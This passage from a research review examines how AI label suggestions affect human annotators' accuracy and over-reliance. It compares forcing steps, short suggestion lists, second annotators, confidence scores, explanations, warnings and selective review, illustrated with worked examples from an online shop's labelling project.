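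The results also don't cover the least careful workers. The researchers excluded 49 of the 260 people they recruited because more than half of each person's answers named an ingredient that wasn't on the plate. A labelling project has to deal with such people too, and someone clicking at random can click through a forcing step.

When a suggestion is delayed, people may answer before it appears. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), participants decided from short medical cases whether a patient needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery, and an AI's advice appeared after a delay. When the advice was wrong, participants gave 34 wrong answers, but they had chosen 26 of these before the advice appeared. They switched to a wrong answer only twice. When the advice was right, they had already chosen 88 of their 132 right answers, and the advice led them to change a wrong answer to a right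 one 15 times. Most people answered first, and the late advice seldom changed their minds, whether it was right or wrong. Delay is also a slow way to get annotators to answer first, since 30-second waits on 1,000 messages add up to more than eight hours.

Buçinca and colleagues offered suggestions on request partly because unsolicited advice can provoke resistance. They don't report how often people asked. In labelling, the worry is that an annotator won't know she needs help. If she thinks the kettle message is a simple case of a missed 14-day limit, she has no reason to press the button. Another annotator might press it every time out of habit, in which case the design only adds a click to an ordinary suggestion.

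A tool can also let people label unaided and interrupt them on only some of their labels. *LabelAId* (2024) tested this in a crowdsourced labelling task. The model interrupted people 172 times, about ten times each, so most labels went through without a prompt. Their labels were more precise than those of a control group that got no prompts, but they placed fewer of them (1,483 against 2,091). We can't tell from precision alone whether people left out only bad labels or also became too cautious to add good ones.

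### Forcing steps and language models

The meal experiment used a simulated AI and short answers, and later studies with language models haven't clearly confirmed its result. Ashktorab and colleagues tried forcing steps on drafted replies and found no statistically significant protective effect, but their study was too small to rule one out.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had a larger sample, of 214 people. Participants reviewed GPT-4o's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. After a first look, one group had to state what a step in the plan assumed, another what would happen if the most important step failed or changed, and a third did both. The control group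 clicked "proceed". Everyone then wrote feedback, which showed whether they had spotted the error.

People who answered the question about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and people who answered the what-if question missed the most. This was the only statistically significant difference in over-reliance. No forcing step differed significantly from the control, so that comparison doesn't support the abstract's statement that the assumptions question reduced over-reliance. The test also treated each person's three answers as independent, which tends to make differences look more certain than they are.

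In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave accurate feedback least often, although in the raw figures it did so most often. The order of all four groups is reversed, and so is the difference between tasks with and without errors. The most likely explanation is that accurate and inaccurate feedback were accidentally swapped in this analysis, which anyone with the data could check quickly. If they were swapped, the assumptions question did improve feedback compared with the control (p = 0.002), and the study supports forcing steps more strongly than its direct comparisons suggest.

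These steps came after people had seen the AI's output, so Ghosh and colleagues didn't test timing. Neither study repeats the meal experiment's designs on a similar scale. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises another disappointing result, from an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. It would be unwise to assume that a forcing step will work in a new task without testing it there.

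### Choosing from a short list

A short list takes less effort than a forcing step. The annotator still has to choose, but from five labels instead of hundreds. Desmond, Ashktorab and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the Speed and Accuracy of Data Labeling*, tested such a list with 54 experienced crowd workers. After 21 practice questions with feedback, the workers sorted 79 short questions to a phone company into 21 labels, such as "network complaints" and "swap device". They earned a two-cent bonus for each right answer.

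Nineteen workers saw all the labels in alphabetical order, without model suggestions. The rest saw the five labels that a model rated most likely, each with a bar showing the model's confidence, and could click "View More" for the full list. Eighteen of them saw suggestions from a weak model trained on only 21 labelled examples, and the other 17 saw suggestions from a stronger one trained on 221.

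| | No help | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's top label was right | – | 44% | 59% |
| Right label was among the five | – | 86% | 94% |
| Workers' accuracy | 72% | 79% | 78% |
| Average time per message | 9.4 seconds | 8.8 seconds | 9.1 seconds |
| Workers opened the full list | – | 29% | 17% |
| Workers chose the top label when it was wrong | – | 11% | 26% |

Both lists seem to have improved accuracy, although only the weak model's advantage over no help was statistically significant (p < 0.03, against p < 0.07 for the strong model). The weak model's first guess was wrong more than half the time, while people working alone were right 72% of the time. Its list could still help them because it contained the right label for 86% of messages, and recognising a label among five is easier than finding it among 21. It would have been a poor source of pre-annotations, because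 the workers would have had to replace most of them.

The lists saved about half a second per message at best. Workers took about 7 seconds with either model when they chose from the five suggested labels. When they opened the full list, they took 15 seconds with the weak model and 18 with the strong one. Desmond and colleagues attribute the delay to the order of the labels. The full list was sorted by the model's confidence, so its order changed with every message and workers couldn't learn where each label was. Some used their browser's search function to find labels. Desmond and colleagues suggest showing an alphabetical list beside the five suggestions, which sounds sensible, but they didn't test it. The messages probably caused part of the delay, since people open the full list when they are unsure, and unaided workers may have been slow on the same messages.

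Desmond and colleagues conclude that their workers did not over-rely on the model. The weak-model group's behavior supports this, because its members chose a wrong top label only 11% of the time. They had evidently noticed how often the model was wrong, and they opened the full list about twice as often as they needed to. Workers' overall rates of agreement with the top label (45% with the weak model and 64% with the strong one) imply that both groups still chose it about nine times in ten when it was right.

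Workers copied more mistakes from the strong model than from the weak one, although the strong model made fewer. Its top label was wrong on about 32 of the 79 messages, and the average worker copied about 8 of those errors. The weak model's top label was wrong on about 44, and the average worker copied about 5. The stronger model didn't make the data more accurate, since workers in both groups averaged around 17 errors each. Copied labels therefore accounted for about half of the errors with the strong model and less than a third with the weak one.

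Workers may have trusted the strong model more and checked it less. Desmond and colleagues favour this explanation and add that the weak model was often highly confident when it was wrong, which may have made people more cautious. But the messages that the strong model still got wrong were probably harder, and people might have chosen the same wrong labels without seeing its suggestions. The unaided group's answers could help to test this. If that group often chose the same wrong labels, difficulty explains much of the 26%.

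### Starting from a filled-in label

Desmond's workers had to click a label before anything entered the dataset, and a pre-annotation removes that step. The evidence on how this affects accuracy is indirect. Levy's clinicians corrected most of the wrong labels in their pre-annotated notes but overlooked more of the missing ones. In a study of vaccine conversations, highlighting GPT-4's labels on the form produced the most unanimous answers. None of these studies showed annotators the same wrong label both as a pre-annotation and as the first entry in a list, so it isn't known how much harm pre-annotation does by itself.

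A middle course is to fill in only the labels that the model usually gets right and leave the rest blank. This is fairly safe when every message needs exactly one label, because the tool can require annotators to choose one before moving on. It is riskier when annotators mark passages in a text, because they may overlook whatever the model left unmarked. Making corrections easy also matters. In the experiment with emissions figures, people who had to type the right value let more wrong suggestions through.

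### Asking a second person

An annotator who answers before seeing the AI's suggestion makes an independent judgement, but she may abandon it once the suggestion appears. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts' AI-assisted estimates were on average about halfway between their independent estimates and the AI's (a weight of advice of 0.51). Under time pressure, the experts moved further towards the AI's estimates. Moving halfway can be sensible, since the average of two estimates is often better than either, but the result is no longer a separate check on the AI. A project that asks annotators to answer first should therefore save both their first and final answers.

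A project can also keep the suggestion hidden. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) examine a method in which a person and an AI answer separately. If they agree, their answer stands; if not, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides. The researchers simulated this with over 41,000 existing answers from ten datasets, all to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake. They compared the method's accuracy with that of people who had received the AI's advice.

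The separate answers led to better results in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. The reason lies in what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed:

| | Person revises her own answer | Second person decides |
|---|---|---|
| AI was right: final answer followed it | 34% | 71% |
| AI was wrong: final answer rejected it | 80% | 47% |

People who had already formed a view tended to keep it, whether or not it was right. A second person, who had no earlier view to defend, agreed with the AI far more often, including when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time across the datasets, bringing in a second person improved the results overall.

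The earlier example of an annotator who gets 800 of 1,000 messages right alone, and a model that gets 900, shows what this means for labelling. Suppose the question is simply whether a message concerns damaged goods, and apply the rates that Berger and colleagues found:

| | Annotator revises her own answer | Second annotator decides |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 770 messages where both were right | 770 | 770 |
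| Right on the 130 where only the model was right | 44 | 92 |
| Right on the 30 where only the annotator was right | 24 | 14 |
| **Right labels at the end** | **838** | **876** |
| **Model's 100 errors still in the data** | **76** | **86** |

The second annotator raises the total by 38 right labels but requires 160 extra judgements, and more of the model's errors go uncorrected. Both arrangements also produce fewer right labels than the model alone, which gets 900 right. Keeping people's answers separate protects them from the model's influence, but the same messages can still be difficult for both people and models.

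The benefit depends heavily on who the second person is. When the first person was of middling ability, the final answers were 9.7 points more accurate with a strong second person than with AI advice, but 3.3 points less accurate with a weak one. Only disagreements need a second opinion, so a project can save its best annotators for them. But disagreements made up 22% to 49% of cases, and they would probably be more common with 300 labels instead of two. With that many labels, the second annotator could also pick a third label and leave no majority. The simulation also can't show how people would behave if they knew they were seeing only disputed cases.

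The alternative is to show everyone's answers to the person who settles a dispute. *Reliance and Automation for Human-AI Collaborative Data Labeling Conflict Resolution* (2022) studied this with 144 crowd workers, who resolved conflicts between earlier annotators. They could also have the system settle whole groups of conflicts automatically. Such conflicts are usually settled by taking the majority label, and the researchers wanted an AI to help find the cases where the majority was wrong. Workers used the automatic option about equally often whether it applied the annotators' labels or the AI's. The researchers conclude only that showing workers the labels chosen by the annotators and the AI "may reduce inappropriate reliance on automation".

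For example, if three annotators chose "unwanted purchase" and the model's label was "damaged goods", the person resolving the conflict could see that the message needs a careful read. If the annotators had already seen the model's suggestion, their agreement with it would be false reassurance. The study also found that automation increased accuracy per unit of time. This ratio can improve when people work faster, even if they make more mistakes. Going from 90% accuracy in 60 minutes to 80% in 40 minutes improves it by a third.

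### Which design for which task?

The table separates what researchers have tested from what seems to follow.

| Task | Design that seems to fit | Tested | Inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label from a long list, with a model that often misses on its first guess | Short list, with the full list in a fixed order beside it | Five suggestions out of 21 labels improved accuracy | The benefit of the fixed order, and of short lists for hundreds of labels |
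| Many simple items and an accurate model | Pre-annotation, with seeded errors to monitor it | Trained clinicians corrected most wrong pre-annotations | That crowd workers would stay as careful when errors are rare |
| A type of item that the model often gets wrong | Answer first, on that type only | Forcing designs reduced over-reliance when a quarter of suggestions were wrong | That the gain carries over to labelling, and that selective use keeps it |
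| Experts who outperform the model | Suggestions on request | Only the meal task, with crowd workers | That experts know when they need help |
| Yes-or-no labels where errors are costly | Separate answers, with a strong annotator for disagreements | Simulations with existing answers | That it works as well in a live project |
| Marking every relevant passage in a text | A first pass without suggestions, then the model's additions | Clinicians missed more unmarked passages when they had pre-annotations | That a first pass would prevent this |
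| Test sets, or labels on which people reasonably disagree | Several annotators who never see suggestions | Suggestions pulled labels towards the model and raised its score | That unaided answers are worth their cost |

Even the arrangement with a second annotator is unsuitable for a test set if it uses the model being tested. The model's errors would go unchecked whenever the first annotator made the same ones, while every disagreement between them would be reviewed.

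A manager can test most of these inferences on a small scale by randomly assigning annotators to two designs and mixing the same gold-labelled messages into both groups' work. She needs plenty of messages with correct suggestions, because the drawbacks of a forcing step appear mainly on those messages.

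## Which added information helps annotators judge a suggestion?

A project manager can also show annotators more than the suggestion itself, such as a confidence score, an explanation, a passage from the source, a warning, or a note that the suggestion came from AI. Any of these may change how many suggestions annotators accept, but the project benefits only if annotators get better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones.

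A notice that is the same on every item, such as "AI can make mistakes", doesn't help annotators tell which suggestions are wrong. At best it makes them check more. Confidence scores and explanations vary from item to item, so they could help annotators find the errors if they look different when the suggestion is wrong.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so that about 80% of the suggestions with a score of 80% are correct. To help annotators find errors, scores also have to be lower on the items the model gets wrong. If the shop's model is right on 90% of messages and shows "90%" beside every label, the score is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help annotators tell which labels are wrong.

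The scores did differ in this way in an experiment reported in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020). Crowd workers decided whether 50 beer reviews were mostly positive or mostly negative. An AI suggested an answer for each review, with a confidence score, and was right on 42. Its raw scores were poorly calibrated, as is common in neural networks, so the researchers first corrected them using other reviews. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 suggestions with the highest scores, but on only 18 of the other 25. Someone who accepted the 25 highest-scoring suggestions without reading the reviews and judged the rest perfectly would have got 49 out of 50.

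The workers averaged 89% with suggestions and scores, better than the AI alone (84%) or unaided people (82%). But no group saw suggestions without scores, so the experiment can't show how much the scores contributed.

In a sample of 409 comments from this and two similar tasks, 22% of people said they had used the scores, and 6% described a cut-off above which they accepted the AI's suggestions without checking them. Most cut-offs were between 80% and 100%, but the lowest was 65%. Two annotators with different cut-offs would check different messages, so it may be better for a project to set one cut-off for everyone.

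People can also ignore scores, as most of Levy's clinicians seem to have done with the flags on low-confidence labels. Bansal's workers found out after each review whether they had been right, so they could learn how reliable the scores were.

### Explanations that make people agree

Bansal and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether explanations help. Many earlier studies had found that they do, but the AI in those studies was much more accurate than the people, so anything that made people follow it would have raised their accuracy. Bansal and colleagues therefore picked items on which the AI and unaided people did about equally well. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews, book reviews or logic questions from a law school admission test.

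For the reviews, some people saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI's answer. Others saw highlights for both possible answers, or phrases that one of the researchers had picked. The law questions came with short written arguments.

None of these explanations clearly improved accuracy over the suggestion and score alone. On the beer reviews and law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people agree with it more often, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Participants rated the explanations the researcher had written as more useful than the automatic ones but were no more accurate with them.

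The book reviews were an exception. Explaining the AI's answer improved people's accuracy on them by about 5% when the answer was wrong. Most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy without help, so the workers may have noticed the mistakes and learned to trust the AI less.

The explanations were meant to help people check the AI. In their comments, 42% of those who had seen an explanation mentioned using it, but only 5% said they had used it to check the AI's reasoning. More people (9%) said that the highlighted words helped them skim the text.

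### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that over-reliance is partly a choice about effort. People can accept the suggestion, check it, or do the task alone, and they pick whichever seems most worthwhile. An explanation should therefore reduce over-reliance if it makes checking much easier.

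They describe this account in words, but a simple inequality captures the choice between accepting and checking. An annotator has reason to check if

c < q × d × V

Here c is the time a check takes, q is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, d is the chance that checking a wrong suggestion leads her to the right answer, and V is the most time she would spend to turn a wrong label into a right one. At the shop, q is 0.1. If d is 0.9 and V is 100 seconds, a check is worth 0.1 × 0.9 × 100 = 9 seconds of her time. She will therefore accept "unwanted purchase" for the kettle message without checking if it takes 30 seconds to find the rule in the returns policy, but she will check if the tool shows her the rule and she can read it in 5 seconds.

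Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. People had to say which of four exits was the way out, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path to the suggested exit. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, highlighting the path made no clear difference to how often people accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, people accepted fewer wrong exits when the path was highlighted. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they weren't just rejecting more suggestions indiscriminately. This fits the account that a highlighted path helps by saving effort, since it saves little in a maze that people can solve at a glance.

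The explanation's format also mattered. When it spelled out the path in words ("left, up, right"), people accepted about as many wrong exits as they did with no explanation. In a small exploratory test, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

Another 114 people earned 1 cent for each maze they got right at some times and 50 cents at others. They accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate. The bonus in the experiment with emissions figures had no such effect. One reason may be that d was low for the errors that broke the project's rules, so raising V could do little.

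### Why the two studies disagree

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. This is plausible for the law questions, where following a written argument is nearly as hard as answering. It is less convincing for the beer reviews, since highlighted words take only a moment to look at.

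Seeing the suggested path cross a wall probably matters as much as the effort of checking it. The researchers designed the maze explanations so that every wrong exit came with a path containing a visible mistake. A beer review that the AI wrongly calls positive usually still contains some positive words, and the explanation highlights them. Checking those words takes little effort but doesn't expose the error.

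The two findings are therefore compatible. The maze results show that explanations can help when they are easy to check and a wrong answer looks wrong, but not that a real model can produce such explanations for labels.

The shop could try to get closer to this by showing the label's definition next to the customer's words that are meant to meet it. "Unwanted purchase" applies only if the customer has changed her mind, and she doesn't say so in the kettle message. If the model highlights "Can I still send it back?", the annotator can quickly see that people with broken kettles ask this too. Like the highlighted passages for drafted replies, this design would still fail when a wrong answer has a plausible source. Neither study tested it.

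Another idea is to show annotators arguments for more than one answer. Bansal and colleagues tried this on items where the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often on those items, but their accuracy didn't clearly improve.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people see the material an AI has gathered but not its conclusion. Crowd workers judged whether single sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. A fact-checking model had searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and reached a verdict. The researchers could show or hide each part of this work.

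The study compared nine kinds of help with no help, assigning different people to each condition, 72 on average. Everyone could also search the web. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the model was least confident. The model's verdicts on these were right only 60.5% of the time. The table shows people's accuracy in most of the conditions.

| What people saw | When the model's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
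|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% (no clear change) |
| Verdict only | Better than no help | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better than no help | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse than no help |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse than no help |
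| Two sets of arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

The full output helped most when the verdict was right, but it misled people when the verdict was wrong. The verdict alone and search results with selected evidence each gave a clear gain when the verdict was right and no clear loss when it was wrong. People shown only the verdict did worse when it was wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant. Only search results with selected evidence clearly raised overall accuracy, from 69.3% without help to 73.3% (p = 0.023).

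The two accuracies for people without help should average about 67%, but the overall figure is 69.3%. If the overall figure is correct, the gain when the verdict was right may have been nearer 5 points than 8. With nine kinds of help compared, at least one would reach an uncorrected p-value this low by chance roughly one time in five.

People who saw only the evidence had no suggested verdict to accept or reject, so they made their own judgement after the model had done much of the searching. This may be why the model's wrong verdicts did them no clear harm. The evidence may also have been sound even when the verdict was wrong, because a model can find the right quotation and draw the wrong conclusion from it. The shop could do the same by showing the annotator the passages on damaged and unwanted goods and leaving the label blank. This would save her the time spent searching the policy,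 but she would still have to choose among 300 labels.

In a later round, the same pool of workers had more practice and were more accurate without help. Evidence no longer made a clear difference, and the version with reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate overall (p = 0.004). A project that tests an aid on beginners should test it again once they have experience.

### Warnings and disclosure

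Every kind of help in this experiment came with warnings that the information could be misleading, and any verdict came with a note that it might be wrong. People still over-relied on some kinds of help. No version omitted the warnings, so over-reliance might have been worse without them.

*Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (Akter, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) compared suggestions with and without a warning. Six analysts studied 23 improvement plans by school principals in Missouri. They used 11 plans to agree on a list of 13 topics, such as "attendance" and "curriculum", then assigned these topics to paragraphs in the other 12. They labelled some plans alone, some with a language model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and a warning to be sceptical because of anchoring.

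| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) | .57 | .71 | .69 |
| Words per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

Suggestions raised agreement with the model by about 19 percentage points, and a simple warning reduced it by only 2 points. Akter and colleagues conclude that such a warning isn't enough to prevent anchoring.

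The conclusion is reasonable for this warning, but the study is too small to rule out a moderate effect. The analysts worked through the three conditions in the same order, with the warning last, so practice may explain why they were fastest with it. Two of the six analysts had already seen the warning while drawing up the topic list, and they may have remembered it when they later saw suggestions without it.

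The paper also reports that suggestions made no statistically significant difference to how often analysts used each topic, and cites this as a sign that they didn't over-rely on the model. This is weak evidence, because an analyst could follow the model by moving "attendance" from one paragraph to another without changing the total. As in the studies of vaccine conversations and policy interviews, though, the suggestions may have produced some of the extra agreement by helping analysts rather than anchoring them.

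Warnings may work better in other settings. According to its title, the study of biased health-care advice mentioned earlier found that warning people about AI error reduced how much of the bias they picked up. It might also help to replace a general warning such as "AI can make mistakes" with one that shows annotators where to look, such as "This model often labels late reports of damage as unwanted purchases." The manager can write such a warning only after finding the pattern, and annotators may then pay less attention to other errors.

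There is little evidence that telling people a suggestion came from AI helps them find errors. In the vaccine study, a note that the list came from AI made little difference, and the education experts who reviewed student work corrected harsh scores less when they thought the scores came from AI. Annotators may have a right to know where a suggestion came from, but managers shouldn't count on the notice to improve the labels.

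### Checking only the doubtful items

So far, annotators have had to look at every suggestion. In selective review, the model labels everything and people check or redo only the items it seems likely to have gotten wrong.

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step process. A language model labels each item and explains its choice. A second model, trained as a verifier, uses the label and explanation to score how likely the label is to be right. People then relabel the items with the lowest scores. An explanation can therefore be useful even if no annotator reads it. Wang and colleagues report that the verifier could identify labels likely to be wrong.

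They also studied whether the people who redo the labels should see the model's label and explanation. Jain and colleagues' results suggest hiding both, at least at first, because people relabel the items on which the model is least reliable.

Projects can choose the doubtful items in several ways. *ACT as Human* (2025) describes some systems that use the model's probability for its own label and others that use a score from a separate model. Jain and colleagues ran their fact-checking model 50 times on each sentence and used the share of valid runs that reached the most common verdict. In a project on satellite images, Beck and colleagues found that using a language model's stated uncertainty could reduce the need for expert annotators.

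*ACT as Human* also warns that more accurate labels don't always produce a better model. If the shop's annotators spend a week correcting rare, garbled messages, the labels will improve, but the new model may not answer ordinary customers any better. The choice of items to review should depend on how useful they are for training as well as how likely their labels are to be wrong.

Jain and colleagues tested selective review on all 1,918 of their sentences. The model alone was right on 87.7%, and the majority answer of unaided people on 80.6%. The researchers used the people's answers only for the 280 sentences on which the model was least confident, and the model's answers for the rest. This raised accuracy to 89.3%, about 30 more sentences than the model alone got right. They chose the cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain is probably slightly overstated.

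When the people handling those 280 sentences saw search results and evidence, accuracy rose from 89.3% to 91.3%. Practice may explain some of this gain, because participants from earlier rounds could take part again. In the later round with more practised workers, selective review reached 90.3%, and AI help no longer improved accuracy.

Other tasks may leave less room for improvement. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was wrong and people were right on just 8.9% of items, so even a perfect way of choosing between their judgements could have improved accuracy by no more than 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. The method used to combine them added only 0.4 points. According to *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), the benefit depends on people and the AI making different errors and on having a way to exploit the difference.

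### Finding the confident errors

Under selective review, nobody sees the errors the model makes with high confidence. According to the published figures for the fact-checking experiment, the model was wrong on about 236 of the 1,918 sentences. People reviewed 280 of the sentences, which included about 111 of these errors. The other 125 or so, more than half, were among the 1,638 sentences that nobody reviewed, even though the model's confidence scores were fairly well calibrated.

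A project can catch more errors by sending more items to people for review. In the beer reviews used by Bansal and colleagues, the half with the lowest confidence scores contained seven of the AI's eight errors. But reviewing half of the items is expensive and still misses the model's most confident errors.

Suppose the online shop uses selective review on 1,000 messages, and the model labels 100 of them wrongly. The model's confidence is low for 200 of the messages, and annotators label these from scratch with 85% accuracy.

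| | Model is unsure | Model is confident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Model's wrong labels | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Wrong labels after selective review | 30 | 40 | 70 |

The review removes 30 errors with a fifth of the work of labelling everything by hand. But 30 of the 40 confident errors might be messages like the one about the kettle, in which a customer reports damage after more than 14 days and the model answers "unwanted purchase". Annotators would not find this pattern by reviewing the other 200 messages, however carefully they did it.

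To find such errors, the manager can pick 100 of the 800 confident messages at random and have experts label them without seeing the model's answers. On average, the experts will find five errors. The sample has about a 91% chance of including at least two of the 30 messages about late-reported damage, which may be enough for someone to notice what they have in common.

The manager can then search the remaining "unwanted purchase" labels for words such as "cracked" and "broken". Suppose this search finds 60 messages, including 27 of the 30 errors. If annotators correct 24 of those errors without changing any correct labels, the total falls from 70 errors to 46. People will have labelled or checked about 360 messages instead of 1,000.

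The sample has to be random. If the manager audits the 100 confident messages with the lowest scores, she will probably find more errors per message, but she may miss a pattern among the messages with the highest scores. She also can't use the result to estimate the error rate for all 800.

Even a random audit gives only a rough estimate. Five errors in 100 messages are compatible with an error rate of about 2% to 11%, or 17 to 89 wrong labels among the 800. If the experts find no errors, the rate could still be as high as 3%, or about 24 wrong labels. The manager can narrow the range by auditing a few messages from every batch and adding up the results, as long as she restarts the count whenever the model changes.
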